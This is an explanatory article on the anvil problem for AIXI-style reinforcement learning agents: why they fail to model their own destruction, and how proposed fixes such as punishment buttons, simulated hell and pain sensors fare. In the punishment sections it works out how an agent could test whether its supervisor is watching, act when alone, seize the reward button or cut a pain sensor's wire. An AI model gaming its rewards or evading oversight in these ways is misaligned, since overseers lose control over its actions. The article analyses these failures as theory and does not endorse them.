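# Self-preservation and the immortality problem for reinforcement learning agents that are part of their environment

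## Reinforcement learning agents, their environments and the anvil problem

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn from reward. The agent acts, its environment returns an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent tries to maximize its total reward. The usual mathematics treats the agent as separate from its environment, but every physical agent is part of its environment. A robot's controller, for example, runs on a computer that some of the robot's available actions would destroy. The immortality problem arises when an agent reasons as if it will keep receiving inputs and making choices whatever happens to the computer it runs on. In the best-known case, the anvil problem, a hypothetical agent drops an anvil on its own hardware because it cannot represent that this would end its thinking.

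Theorists have mostly studied the problem in AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can build AIXI, since no algorithm computes its choices exactly. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still describes it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence, but acknowledges a significant gap between the theory and AI practice. AIXI is useful here because nearly all its assumptions are in one equation, so one can identify where that equation leaves out the agent's own destruction.

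### The loop of action, percept and reward

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), an agent and its environment take turns in numbered cycles. In cycle $k$ the agent emits an action, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward. The history at any point is the alternating record of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for each possible history, and the best policy is the one that collects the most reward between the present cycle and some last cycle $m$, the horizon. If the future is endless, the sum of rewards may grow without limit, so many versions discount future rewards. A reward $n$ cycles away is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

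Suppose a fruit-picking robot has one tree, two actions (pick and wait) and three cycles. Picking in the first cycle earns a reward of 2. Fruit left to ripen earns 3 in the second cycle or 5 in the third, and a bare tree earns nothing. With a horizon of one cycle, the robot should pick at once. With a horizon of three, it should wait twice and then pick, for a total of 5. If rewards are discounted by half per cycle, picking in the first, second or third cycle is worth 2, 1.5 or 1.25 respectively, so the robot should again pick at once. In the plan that waits twice, the first wait has value only because the robot will still be there to pick in the third cycle.

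Hutter models the agent and the environment as Turing machines, which are abstract models of a computer. The agent writes its actions on one shared tape, and the environment writes percepts on another. Each machine also does its calculations on a work tape that the other cannot access. The environment can therefore affect the agent only through the percepts it sends.

### How AIXI chooses

If the agent knew its environment, it could find the best policy by exhaustive search, adding up the rewards for every policy and choosing the one with the highest total. Hutter designed AIXI for an unknown environment, so it considers every computable environment at once. Each hypothesis is a program $q$ that reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. Before any evidence arrives, each program has a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight.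 This is the Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff devised for predicting sequences, and it formalizes the old advice to prefer simple explanations. As percepts come in, AIXI discards the programs that predicted something else. The remaining programs keep their relative weights, as in Bayesian updating when each hypothesis makes definite predictions.

Suppose only two programs remain for the orchard. In one, fruit ripens as described. The other is three bits longer and adds a frost at the end of the first cycle that ruins any fruit still on the tree. The shorter program has eight times the weight of the longer, so their weights are 8/9 and 1/9. Picking at once earns 2 under both programs. Waiting earns 5 under the shorter program and 0 under the longer, an expected reward of about 4.4, so AIXI waits. If it then observes frost, that rules out the shorter program, and the longer one has all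 the weight.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, write the full rule for the action in cycle $k$ as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, and $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program. The agent chooses the action with the highest value. To find that value, it averages the total reward from cycle $k$ to cycle $m$ over the percepts that may follow, supposing the best action in the next cycle, averaging over the percepts that may follow that, and so on to cycle $m$. Each possible course of events counts in proportion to the combined weight of all the programs that would print exactly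 those observations and rewards in response to those actions. The past percepts are among the $o$'s and $r$'s, so the last sum excludes any program that got any of them wrong, and updating needs no separate step.

The case for AIXI as a gold standard rests on how little it assumes about its environment. *From AGI to ASI* notes that AIXI's class of environments is far broader than those of ordinary machine learning, which often assumes, for example, that the present state alone determines what comes next. Hutter shows that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in one. His "HeavenHell" example shows why this guarantee is weaker than it may sound. The first action decides whether every later reward is 1 or 0, and the right action differs between two possible worlds, so no agent that starts without knowing which world it is in can do well in both. The theory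 therefore does not guarantee that an agent will avoid mistakes that cannot be undone.

### Alexei, Emmy and the missing self

The maxima for the later cycles in the formula, up to $\max_{a_m}$, represent the agent's future actions. In each of those cycles, the agent is supposed to read the history, run the same calculation and emit the best action. According to *Anvil Problem*, an entry in the Alignment Forum wiki, the difficulty is that the definition has the agent go on choosing the maximising action up to the horizon, even after an event that predictably destroyed its machinery for choosing.

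The orchard example shows the size of the error. Suppose lightning strikes the robot during its second cycle under the tree and fuses its processor, so that it outputs "wait" forever. Waiting twice is then worth nothing. But if the program models only the tree and the fruit, the formula gives waiting twice a value of 5, because the maximum over the third action selects "pick". A more elaborate program could reproduce the effect of the damage by ignoring the third action, much as it would model a jammed arm. The formula would still take the maximum over that action, whichever program was used.

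For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes' separation of mind from matter. AIXI's policy is fixed, and nothing that happens in the environment overwrites it. They write $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$ for the probability that an environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The double bar separates the percepts, which a hypothesis has to predict, from the actions, which it takes as given without having to explain where they come from. An agent that reasons this way is a Cartesian agent.

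Demski and Garrabrant explain the alternative through two characters. One is Alexei, a video game player whose situation AIXI describes mathematically. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, and can treat himself as an indivisible atom outside the game. When his character dies, the screen goes dark, but Alexei is still in his chair holding the controller.

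Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve, which makes her an embedded agent. Demski and Garrabrant list four marks of her condition: she has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and her parts are similar to the parts of everything else. The marks overlap. Emmy can improve herself because she consists of parts, and for the same reason an anvil can rearrange the parts she thinks with. Even the word "choose" becomes awkward in her case, since her decision is one more fact about the world and only one action ever happens. (Hutter, in 2003, also described AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment. He meant only that the two are connected, and by the later usage AIXI is the standard example of an agent that is not embedded.)

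### Outside its own hypothesis class

AIXI has another difficulty with seeing itself, which would remain even if somebody repaired the maxima. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer can at least approximate from below, by running a program whose estimates only ever rise. AIXI's own choices depend on a sum over infinitely many programs, and Wyeth and Hutter place them at a harder level of incomputability than anything in that class. No hypothesis therefore contains a working AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that when two AIXIs share a world, each is part of the other's environment, so the true environment is not among those that either considers. The same reasoning applies to a single AIXI that looks in a mirror and tries to account for the machine it sees. Proofs that a Bayesian agent will learn its environment usually require the true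 environment to be among its hypotheses, so they don't apply in these cases.

How much this matters in practice is debatable. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) is a dialogue between Bensinger, who presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of his own, and Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Xia objects that a small program can contain true generalisations about a larger one, just as a brain can think about a galaxy without being as complex as one. She adds that one of AIXI's hypotheses surely simulates a person who understands AIXI's predicament. Bensinger replies that AIXI has no grounds for deferring to that program, because a program gains weight by predicting percepts better than other programs do, and understanding brain damage does not improve its predictions while the brain is still intact.

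A computable agent might escape the limit, and Hutter constructed one, AIXItl. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, the 2000 report that introduced AIXI, describes how the agent runs every program of up to $l$ bits for up to $t$ steps per cycle and picks the best output. A proof system screens the programs so that none is chosen because it overestimates its reward. The procedure takes on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps.

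Suppose $t$ is one second of computing and $l$ is 20 bits. AIXItl then needs about a million seconds, or twelve days, to choose an action. Its candidate programs must each finish within a second, so none can simulate a process that takes twelve days per output. If $l$ is 1,000 bits, which is still a short program, AIXItl needs about $10^{301}$ times $t$. More generally, Bensinger states that the whole of AIXItl is never in its own hypothesis space, and that two identical copies that met could not fully understand each other. AIXItl is too large to model itself fully, whereas AIXI can't do so because it is uncomputable. Demski and Garrabrant count this size limit among the features of any embedded agent.

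Neither limit rules out a partial model. An agent with a camera could learn a lot about the metal box in the corner, including its power supply and what heavy objects do to it. Hutter expects this would be enough to keep AIXI from dropping the anvil.

### Where the anvil came from

The anvil example comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Anvil Problem* quotes him as predicting that both AIXI and AIXItl would sooner or later "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what happens", because they cannot conceive that an outside event could change the structure of their own computations. He made the remark in a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, before its threads moved to the forum LessWrong. He was replying to the common claim at the time that, with enough processor time, one could build a working AI out of AIXItl. He also argued that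 anyone with the computing power to run AIXItl could run other programs as large, and the world would then contain things that AIXItl could not model.

Bensinger's dialogue is the fullest early treatment of the idea. His AIXI always predicts that its future actions will result from updating on its present memories, whatever has happened to the material that stores them. When Xia asks what the agent would expect to experience after the blow, Bensinger answers that this depends on the agent's past. An AIXI that has spent its life in a laboratory will probably expect to go on seeing the laboratory. One that has noticed grit on its camera lens may expect to see better once the camera is smashed, and another may expect to lift heavier objects once its clumsy body is gone. Bensinger compares these agents to people who accept that partial brain damage impairs the mind but believe that destroying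 the brain completely frees the mind.

Yudkowsky's reason does not fully support his conclusion. An agent that cannot represent its own destruction has no special motive to avoid the anvil, but that does not give it a motive to drop it. AIXI experiments only when it expects the information to lead to reward. There is also a reasonable argument for the opposite conclusion. According to *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AIXI's drive to maximise its rewards would arguably lead it to seek power, even at the expense of its creators, and an agent that accumulates power would presumably look after its equipment. Eleven years after Bensinger, Wyeth and Hutter still refer to "commonly asserted" failures and set out to prove that they occur.

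*AIXI and Existential Despair*, a post from the same community, makes a different prediction. It accepts that a physical approximation of AIXI would tend to dismantle itself for spare parts and could not recognise itself in a mirror, but regards these as mild failures. It argues that the agent is more likely to learn a physical model of the world, come to doubt that its decisions have any effect, and then behave erratically. This might happen because a program that simulates the computer's circuits can predict what the robot does without using the action that AIXI gives it as input, so all actions start to look alike if such programs gain weight. If that is right, learning more about its hardware does not fix a Cartesian agent's problem and may well make it worse.

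### Three claims under one name

People who say that AIXI would drop the anvil may mean that it cannot represent its own destruction, that it can represent this but assigns it a low probability, or that it represents its destruction but expects no loss of reward from it. A designer would have to change the agent's hypotheses in the first case, its evidence or prior weights in the second, and its rewards in the third.

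Yudkowsky's wording commits him to the claim about representation, and Bensinger defends a version of it in the discussion under his dialogue. AIXI's hypotheses concern its own inputs and their possible causes, and Bensinger argues that a program that halts is closer to a prediction that everything ends than to a picture of a world that continues without AIXI. Cyan, a commenter and practising statistician, replied that the hypotheses are programs that may simulate an entire universe, including one from which the agent is absent. Cyan seems right about the programs, since one of them can simulate a crushed robot and a world that continues around it. However, AIXI's formula uses only the percepts that the program outputs, and it still maximises over the next action after the robot has been crushed. Cole Wyeth has since pointed out there that standard AIXI does consider histories that end, because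 some programs run forever without printing anything more. AIXI can therefore represent an end to its percepts, but it cannot represent losing the power to choose while the percepts continue.

The claim about probability is that AIXI has a hypothesis of the right kind but gives it too little weight. Bensinger argues for this from program length. A program that reproduces the agent's whole past and then stops needs extra bits for the instruction to stop, and a program without that instruction fits the evidence equally well. Nothing in the agent's past supports the longer program, since every punishment and every period of darkness has ended. Bensinger asks the reader to imagine being injured by a toaster in freakish ways all morning, and then to judge how likely it is that toasting one more slice will end the universe. Ten extra bits would leave the stopping program with about a thousandth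 of the other program's weight, and a hundred would leave it with practically none.

The participants could not settle how many bits it takes. Cyan thought that the penalty might instead fall on a program that makes an exception for one particular computer. An agent that has learned how the physical world works has seen anvils flatten many kinds of objects, so such a program needs extra bits to specify the exception. Another commenter, itaibn0, answered that every program to which AIXI gives serious weight already singles out that computer, since the program has to match the data that arrive there. Cyan admitted to arguing from intuition, and nobody in the exchange counted the bits.

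An agent might also learn from experience that it can be destroyed. itaibn0 proposed an AIXI that runs on several machines in different places, with shared data. It could destroy one machine, notice that it no longer sees or does anything in that location, and draw conclusions about losing the rest. Another reader objected that an AIXI which watches its twin being destroyed learns nothing about death, because it only receives another percept and its own inputs continue as before. The reply described several AIXItls in one room that can read each other's inputs. If an anvil fell on one, the others would read garbage from it and, if they had already concluded that they all work in the same way, would avoid anvils. The distributed agent is still the harder case for Bensinger, because it loses part of itself.

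An agent with no false beliefs can still fail to protect itself if it is indifferent to its own destruction. In the discussion of the distributed agent, one reader asked how AIXI would get from "I will receive blank input from this city" to caring about it. The reply was that even an agent with a perfect understanding of its own hardware has no reason to protect its machines if destroying them does not reduce the reward it collects. AIXI values percepts only for the rewards in them, and only up to the horizon. The fruit-picking robot guards its processor while it is waiting for a reward of 5. Once it has picked the fruit in the third and last cycle, it has no reason to step aside, even if it predicts the anvil correctly in every detail.

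## Teaching the agent to avoid damage with punishment signals

Designers who cannot correct an agent's beliefs about its own destruction can still change its rewards. They give the agent a low or negative reward, called a punishment signal, in dangerous situations, and the agent avoids those situations to increase its total reward. If this works, the agent could protect its hardware even while assuming that its percepts and choices will never end.

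In Bensinger's dialogue, this proposal comes from Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI whose opinions are not necessarily those of Hutter or any other AIXI researcher. She first suggests giving AIXItl the self-knowledge it lacks. A scanner would pass over its transistors and report the state of each one as a 0 or a 1, so that the agent could learn how its hardware, body and behaviour are related. Bensinger replies that AIXItl could predict every reading correctly and still assume that its memories will stay intact. Xia then suggests correcting the agent's behaviour instead of its beliefs.

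### The punishment button

Xia takes the mechanism from Hutter. A human supervisor watches the agent and has one button that raises its reward, pressed when it does the right thing, and another that lowers it. When the agent starts to lift an anvil above its head, the supervisor lowers its reward a little. If it plays near an active volcano, the supervisor rewards it for each step away from the rim. Since AIXI favours short programs, it would probably link low reward to anything that crushes or burns, and so avoid dropping the anvil. Xia argues that it does not need to understand that the anvil would kill it.

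The volcano rule needs a correction that the dialogue doesn't mention. If steps away from the rim are rewarded and steps towards it go unpunished, the agent can collect unlimited reward by walking back and forth. Gwern's essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* mentions a simulated bicycle rider that was rewarded for getting nearer to a target but not punished for moving away, and learned to ride round the target in a loop. The essay also quotes Brian Tomasik's warning, which he credits to Lenhart Schubert, that an agent rewarded for avoiding injury would seek out danger so that it could enjoy returning to safety. The supervisor can prevent this by making the penalty for a step towards the rim equal to the reward for a step away from it.

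### Dangers without a warning

Bensinger's first objection is that some dangers give no sign until it is too late. If the agent's job is to cure cancer, the supervisor can punish it for going anywhere near a cliff, but an agent that rescues mountain climbers has to work at the edge and choose exactly the right movements. Trial and error is an unreliable way to learn those movements because a single wrong one destroys the agent.

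Xia replies that the designers can put the agent through a long training phase in a controlled environment, with modifications that are only just safe. For example, they might hold a magnet to one of its fuses and let it see its right arm slow down. She expects the agent to have a correct model of its own hardware after enough of this training, and the designers can then release it. Bensinger objects that the agent may not learn to avoid damaging its memory. The trainers can let it tamper with its recent memories and punish it more the more it tampers, but it learns little if the tampering makes it forget the lesson. Xia calls this a straw proposal, because the trainers would punish the agent as it approached the memory bank, before it had touched anything.

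Her reply works when the agent can see that it is approaching danger and has no good reason to do so, so it doesn't help the mountain rescuer. The objection also applies to agents other than AIXI. One commenter on the dialogue wrote that, without parental precautions and supervision, the commenter's own children would long since have been maimed or killed by exactly this sort of mistake. Bensinger agreed that the right agent design might be necessary but not sufficient, and that the agent would also need large and representative data.

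### What the supervisors think is deadly

The button also makes the agent dependent on its programmers' ideas of what is dangerous. Xia thinks this objection underrates AIXI, because AIXI is best at generalising from examples. She argues that after seeing eight deadly things that bring punishment as they come closer, it will make a good prediction about the ninth.

Bensinger accepts that AIXI is good at prediction, but points out that it is predicting when the button will be pressed. Suppose an odourless gas in the laboratory slowly corrodes memory chips, and none of the engineers knows this. A good enough predictor could work out both the chemistry and the engineers' ignorance of it. It would then correctly predict no punishment for drawing the gas in through its cooling fans, and it would have no other reason to avoid the gas. It would therefore avoid only the dangers its supervisors knew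 about, even if it could predict far more than they could.

Xia could answer that AIXI should give more weight to the rule "damage brings punishment" than to "damage that the engineers recognise brings punishment", because the first rule is shorter. That would protect the agent from the gas, but only until the engineers overlooked some other damage. The shorter rule would then have made a wrong prediction, and AIXI discards any program that contains it. To preserve the rule, the engineers would have to notice and punish all damage.

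### The cliff calculation

Even a danger that the supervisors know about may tempt the agent. Its trainers have given it only small, brief punishments, and it may suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of a cliff. Bensinger argues that a prudent Bayesian agent would then jump to find out, because nobody has taught it to expect zero reward forever.

Some numbers show when this happens. Suppose ordinary life on the clifftop is worth a total reward of 60. With probability $p$, a jump leads to something that raises the total to 100. A supervisor who is watching subtracts $P$ when the agent approaches the edge, and the agent believes with probability $q$ that someone is watching. An agent that expects to go on living assumes that it will still have its ordinary 60 if it finds nothing at the bottom. For this agent, the value of jumping is

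$$100p + 60(1-p) - qP = 60 + 40p - qP,$$

so it jumps when $40p$ exceeds $qP$. Now take an agent that values death at 0 and believes that the fall will kill it unless the large reward is there. For this agent, jumping is worth $100p - qP$. It jumps only if $p$ exceeds 0.6, whether or not anyone is watching, and a chance of punishment makes it demand a still higher $p$.

Let $p$ be 0.1 and $P$ be 100. Staying on the clifftop is worth 60 to both agents, and jumping is worth the following:

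| Probability of being watched | Agent that expects to go on living | Agent that values death at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −36 | −90 |
| 0.04 | 60 | 6 |
| 0 | 64 | 10 |

The agent that expects to go on living jumps when $q$ is below 0.04. The other agent stays on the clifftop in every row, and would do so even without the supervisor.

Xia first tries to solve the problem by making the punishments grow so steeply towards the edge that the agent expects an infinite punishment for going over it. Bensinger objects that this invites Pascal's mugging, where a tiny probability of an infinite loss outweighs every ordinary consideration. AIXI gives some weight to very strange programs, and any that predicted an infinite punishment could control its behaviour. Xia then drops "infinite" and proposes a series of punishments that teaches the agent to expect a very large but finite one.

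Bensinger estimates that the expected punishment would have to be about as large as all the reward the agent could collect up to its horizon, which is 100 in the example. Under constant supervision, any punishment above 40 keeps this agent on the clifftop, because the jump can never add more than 40 to the reward it already expects. With less supervision, the punishment $P$ has to exceed $40p/q$, where $q$ is the probability the agent assigns to being watched. If $p$ is 0.1, $P$ must be more than 40 when $q$ is 0.1 and more than 400 when $q$ is 0.01. If the agent is certain that it is alone, no punishment is large enough.

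A drawback of large punishments, Bensinger warns, is that fear of them might dominate everything the agent does. Suppose the rescue robot sees a climber stuck near the edge. Saving the climber would add 20 to its ordinary 60, with a 1% risk of a fatal fall. An agent that assigns death a value of 0 values the rescue at 79.2 and attempts it. An agent that expects to go on living but to be punished by 100 for approaching the edge values the rescue at −20 and stays where it is. The supervisor could withhold the punishment on this occasion, but would first have to judge whether the rescue was worth the risk, which is a judgement the designers presumably wanted the robot to make.

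### When nobody is watching

AIXI can also learn where the punishments come from. In Bensinger's example, it observes that the supervisor's hands move towards the button whenever it is about to lose reward, and correctly hypothesizes that there would be no punishment without the hands. It would test this by going to the edge alone if it had the opportunity.

Xia wanted the punishments to rise step by step so that the agent could learn about cliffs safely, but gradual punishments also let the agent test whether the supervisor is watching while risking only a small loss. Suppose $p$ is still 0.1, the agent thinks there is an even chance that someone is watching, and the punishment for the first step towards the edge is 1. Jumping straight away would lower its expected total by 46. But it can take one step and wait. If it is punished, it goes back, having lost 1. If nothing happens, it concludes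 that it is alone and jumps, for an expected gain of 4. The expected total from this plan is 1.5 higher than from staying put.

If a watching supervisor always punishes the first step immediately, an agent that takes this step unpunished can infer that no one is watching, even if the cameras are hidden. The supervisor could instead wait until the end of the day to punish, so that the agent learns nothing from the absence of an immediate punishment. With $P = 100$, believing that slightly more than one approach in 25 gets caught would then be enough to deter the agent. However, the delay makes it harder for the agent to work out which of the day's actions is being punished.

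In the dialogue, Xia does not directly answer the supervision objection. She asks whether AIXItl would help at all in solving such problems, and Bensinger doubts it. If designers reward the agent for upgrading its hardware, it learns which movements look enough like self-improvement to make a human press the reward button. It might also decide to seize the button.

Bensinger's underlying objection is that the designers want an excellent predictor to make a false prediction. They cannot punish the agent after a fatal fall, so the huge punishment it expects at the bottom of the cliff will never arrive. The expected punishment substitutes for a belief the agent lacks, that the fall would end its ordinary life. That belief would keep the agent on the clifftop without any punishment. Without it, the agent becomes less safe as it learns more about its supervisors, because it can learn that they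 cannot punish it after the fall.

### The simulated before-life

Xia next suggests making the agent expect suffering from death itself, so that nobody has to stand by to press a button. The designers first run the agent in a simulation of hell, then connect it to its body. Because the agent remembers awful experiences from before it had a body, Xia expects it to infer that they will return if its body is destroyed. She argues that it would behave exactly like an agent that fears annihilation, and that the fear matters more than the reason for it.

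The cliff example supports her claim, as long as the agent holds the belief strongly enough. If it expects a hell worth a total of 0 after a fatal fall, it values the jump at $100p$, just as the unsupervised agent that values death at 0 does. The agent doesn't have to be certain of the hell. When $p$ is 0.1, believing in it with a probability of about 7% is enough to stop the agent from jumping.

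Bensinger doubts that the designers could confine the false belief to the cases where they want it. The simplest program that generates both ordinary physics and a hell may differ in many unexpected ways from the simplest program that generates ordinary physics alone, so the agent might acquire other delusions too. Xia replies that AIXI would test those delusions and find them false. Bensinger answers that if the agent is too frightened to test its belief in hell, the fear may well spread and keep it from other useful actions. If it does run tests, it should eventually discover that some humans once put it in a simulation, and that this has no bearing on what an anvil would do. It would then go back to expecting to survive the anvil's blow.

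The worry about spreading delusions is speculative, since neither of them works out what the simplest such program would contain. The argument from testing is stronger because it relies only on AIXI's ability to learn. An agent may never test the belief by dying, but it can study its own records, the laboratory and the people who built the simulation. Each discovery lowers the probability it assigns to hell, and in the cliff example the protection fails once that probability drops below 7%.

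Bensinger also cites Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that an agent with almost any goal and a reasonable understanding of the world has reason to avoid being destroyed, because it could no longer pursue the goal. The before-life instead instills the fear first, in the hope that it will make up for the missing understanding. Bensinger sees no reason to expect that it will if the agent's beliefs about death are systematically false.

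### Pain sensors in the body

Cole Wyeth has suggested a practical measure that needs neither a supervisor nor a false belief. Engineers who give AIXI a robot body can add sensors that lower its reward when the body is damaged. A critic objected that it would be hard to explain to AIXI what "its body" is, since AIXI starts out by considering every computable universe. Wyeth answered that nobody has to explain it, because the engineers decide where to put the sensors. The agent receives low rewards from them long before it knows what they mean, and it learns what causes them as its model of the world improves.

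This kind of sensor responds to the damage itself, so the agent gains nothing by learning when its supervisors are away. Suppose a hard landing carries a pain penalty of 100, and the agent is certain that its sensors will register it. At $p = 0.1$, jumping is worth −36, whether or not anyone is watching. Learning how pressure sensors work only makes the agent more confident in its prediction. The sensors also detect some dangers the engineers didn't anticipate, as long as these produce heat, pressure or strain. They might still miss the gas that corrodes memory chips.

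Pain sensors work best for damage that the agent survives. A fatal impact also destroys the sensors, and an agent that has seen broken sensors stop sending signals may expect all of them to stop at once. If it expects to register only 3 units of pain before they break, and then to carry on as usual, it values jumping at 61 and jumps. It again falsely believes that it will go on making choices, because it learned about injury from the sensors but did not learn that its choices could end.

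Engineers might therefore treat silence from a sensor as severe pain. One commenter on Bensinger's dialogue proposed a stronger rule: the agent's utility falls to zero if a certain computer stops working, or if certain bits change without passing a check. The commenter expected such an agent to act as if it had a "genocidally dangerous fear of death" without understanding death at all. Another reader thought it probably wouldn't drop the anvil but wouldn't improve itself either, presumably because a rule against altering the machine also rules out upgrades. AIXI poses a further difficulty because it maximizes only rewards that arrive as percepts. It would have to learn to expect those zeros before the computer stopped working, when it could not yet have received any for that reason.

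### If the agent can switch off the sensor

An agent that maximises reward has a motive to disconnect a device that lowers its reward. In the cliff example, the agent that expects to go on living has no reason not to jump except the pain. If it cuts the wire and then jumps, its expected total rises from 60 to 64, and it also avoids the pain of every later bump and burn. The agent that values death at 0 might cut the wire too, perhaps keeping the sensor's readings as a useful warning and removing only the deduction from its reward. But it would still stay on the clifftop, because even without the pain the jump is worth only 10 to it.

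People with leprosy have faced a similar choice. According to the International Leprosy Association, the hand surgeon Paul Brand pioneered the idea that leprosy patients lose fingers and toes to preventable infection, after injuries they did not feel, rather than because their flesh decays on its own. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes his attempts over several years to build an artificial replacement for pain. Computerised gloves and socks measured heat and pressure and warned patients of danger. The patients ignored the warnings because stopping was inconvenient and carrying on had an immediate benefit. Brand's team then added electric shocks, but some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again.

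Gwern concludes that pain has to affect a person's planning whether or not they want it to, and that they must not be able to turn it off. The patients knew what the device was for and presumably knew that they were mortal, and they still turned it off. However, they were weighing a small immediate gain against later ulcers and infections, and people often give too little weight to later harm. AIXI adds up its rewards without that weakness, so it would disconnect the sensor only if it expected a higher total as a result. Its choice again depends on how much reward it expects to lose from the damage.

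### People who feel no pain

Another reason Hutter is confident that AIXI would not drop the anvil, Wyeth reports, is that humans historically believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine. But those humans felt pain, so they would pull their hands out of a fire whatever they believed about the soul. Gwern has pressed this point in discussion with Wyeth. To use humans as proof that an agent can solve the anvil problem without a built-in penalty for bodily damage, someone would have to show that humans manage without pain.

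A few people are born unable to feel pain, usually because of a rare genetic mutation, and many of them injure themselves badly. The case report *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy* describes a 42-year-old man who bit his fingers as a baby, had repeated painless fractures from the age of ten and later often burned his fingers on cigarettes. By his thirties, fractures and many small injuries had deformed his joints. His older brother had similar symptoms and died in an accident. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients* covers five people with another genetic form of the condition. They could roughly tell hot from cold but could not recognise harmful extremes, so they remained at risk of injury from both. All five had normal intellect, so a lack of intelligence doesn't explain such injuries.

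Gwern takes the case closest to the anvil example from a magazine article. A boy in northern Pakistan, who was said to feel no pain, walked on burning coals and stabbed himself with knives to entertain crowds. He died of injuries from jumping off a roof as part of a stunt, even though he must have known that people can die.

These cases show that knowing about death does not replace pain, but they are weaker evidence that such knowledge does nothing. Much of the damage comes from events too small for anyone to connect with dying. Gwern describes a woman from a textbook on pain who ruined her knees, hips and spine. Her surgeon blamed her failure to shift her weight when standing or to turn over in her sleep. She lacked moment-by-moment information about her joints, which no belief about death would have supplied. The rooftop leap carried an obvious risk of death, but people who feel pain normally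 also die in stunts, and nobody can learn from the pain of a fall that kills at once. Doctors are also more likely to write about patients who have hurt themselves.

Reasoning can partly replace pain as a way to avoid injury. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers without distress from the age of six months. At four she broke a bone in her foot, and doctors took weeks to discover the break. By five she had stopped biting her fingers because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. *Neuropathic pain in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* describes a 37-year-old woman who had injured her eyes and tongue, burned herself and broken bones as a child, but had no other notable medical history before she gave birth.

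AIXI plans perfectly, given its beliefs, but it assumes that it will always have another choice to make. Gwern concedes that a superintelligent machine might not need pain if it could plan every movement taking all possible damage into account. Wyeth likewise expects that a sufficiently smart agent with a single goal would not harm itself just because it lacked pain sensors, though he thinks engineers would have to protect it until it had learned enough. Both views depend on the agent counting its own destruction as a loss, because better planning would not otherwise give it a reason to avoid destruction.

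In 2014, a commenter on the dialogue was content to rely on pain, writing that it is imperfect but trains most humans not to do suicidally stupid things, and that an AIXI that destroyed itself would only waste money. Bensinger replied that it would also waste time and intellectual resources, and that people who feel pain still text while driving. An AI that depended on punishment would need a human to look after it, as a young child does, which would limit how far it could outperform humans in adapting to new situations.

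Bensinger's main answer was that the mistakes have different sources. A newborn that has never seen anyone get hurt may do something fatal because it has too little data, and more data would help. AIXI's designers wanted it to make only mistakes of that kind. If AIXI drops the anvil because its starting assumptions are wrong, more data may never correct the error, and an agent able to rewrite its own program might improve everything else about itself and leave that error in place. Bensinger wrote that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death and eventually arrived at one.

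## Treating death as the end of the agent's observations

AIXI may have had a conception of death from the start, if some of its hypotheses describe worlds in which its percepts stop. In Bensinger's dialogue, Xia assumes designers would have to add such hypotheses and suggests several ways to do it.

### Xia's edits

Xia first argues that AIXI's horizon amounts to death, because AIXI may expect to have experiences after its last cycle but gives them no value. Bensinger replies that the programmer sets the horizon in advance, so it has nothing to do with when a disaster might destroy the agent. A robot with a horizon of 1,000 cycles that crushes itself in cycle 5 will still have counted on rewards from the remaining 995.

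Xia then proposes to delete every hypothesis in which rewards stay above the minimum after percepts that a programmer would recognise as signs of imminent death. The other hypotheses would keep their relative weights, so the result would stay close to Solomonoff's prior. Bensinger answers that this rule would help, but AIXI's definition offers no way to write it. The programmers would have to list every sequence of webcam images that might come just before a fatal accident, and even a black-and-white camera with 100 pixels can produce about $10^{30}$ different images. They could easily delete hypotheses that predict rewards after a certain clock tick, but this would not help.

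Xia next proposes letting the programs that represent environments print a 2, meaning "DEATH", as well as 0s and 1s. This alone changes nothing, because AIXI would predict a 2 like any other symbol and predict more 0s and 1s after it. Xia therefore deletes all programs that print anything else after a 2. Programmers could easily write this rule, since it involves only symbols and not what they depict. She then realises that programs that halt would serve the same purpose, and that halting is more like what really happens at death, when the machine that supplies the agent's experiences stops running.

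Bensinger's objection to both versions is again that a program which stops, or prints 2s forever, is always longer than some program that fits the same history and carries on. Xia's counterexample is that a Solomonoff predictor that has seen 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 should give a high probability to 2 followed by endless zeros. Bensinger replies that going from 2 to 0 is a mild change, whereas the end of the sequence is more like seeing only numbers and then "PINEAPPLE". Xia says that endless zeros are all she needs. Bensinger doubts that the complicated past of an agent at the edge of a cliff will look like a countdown.

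### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

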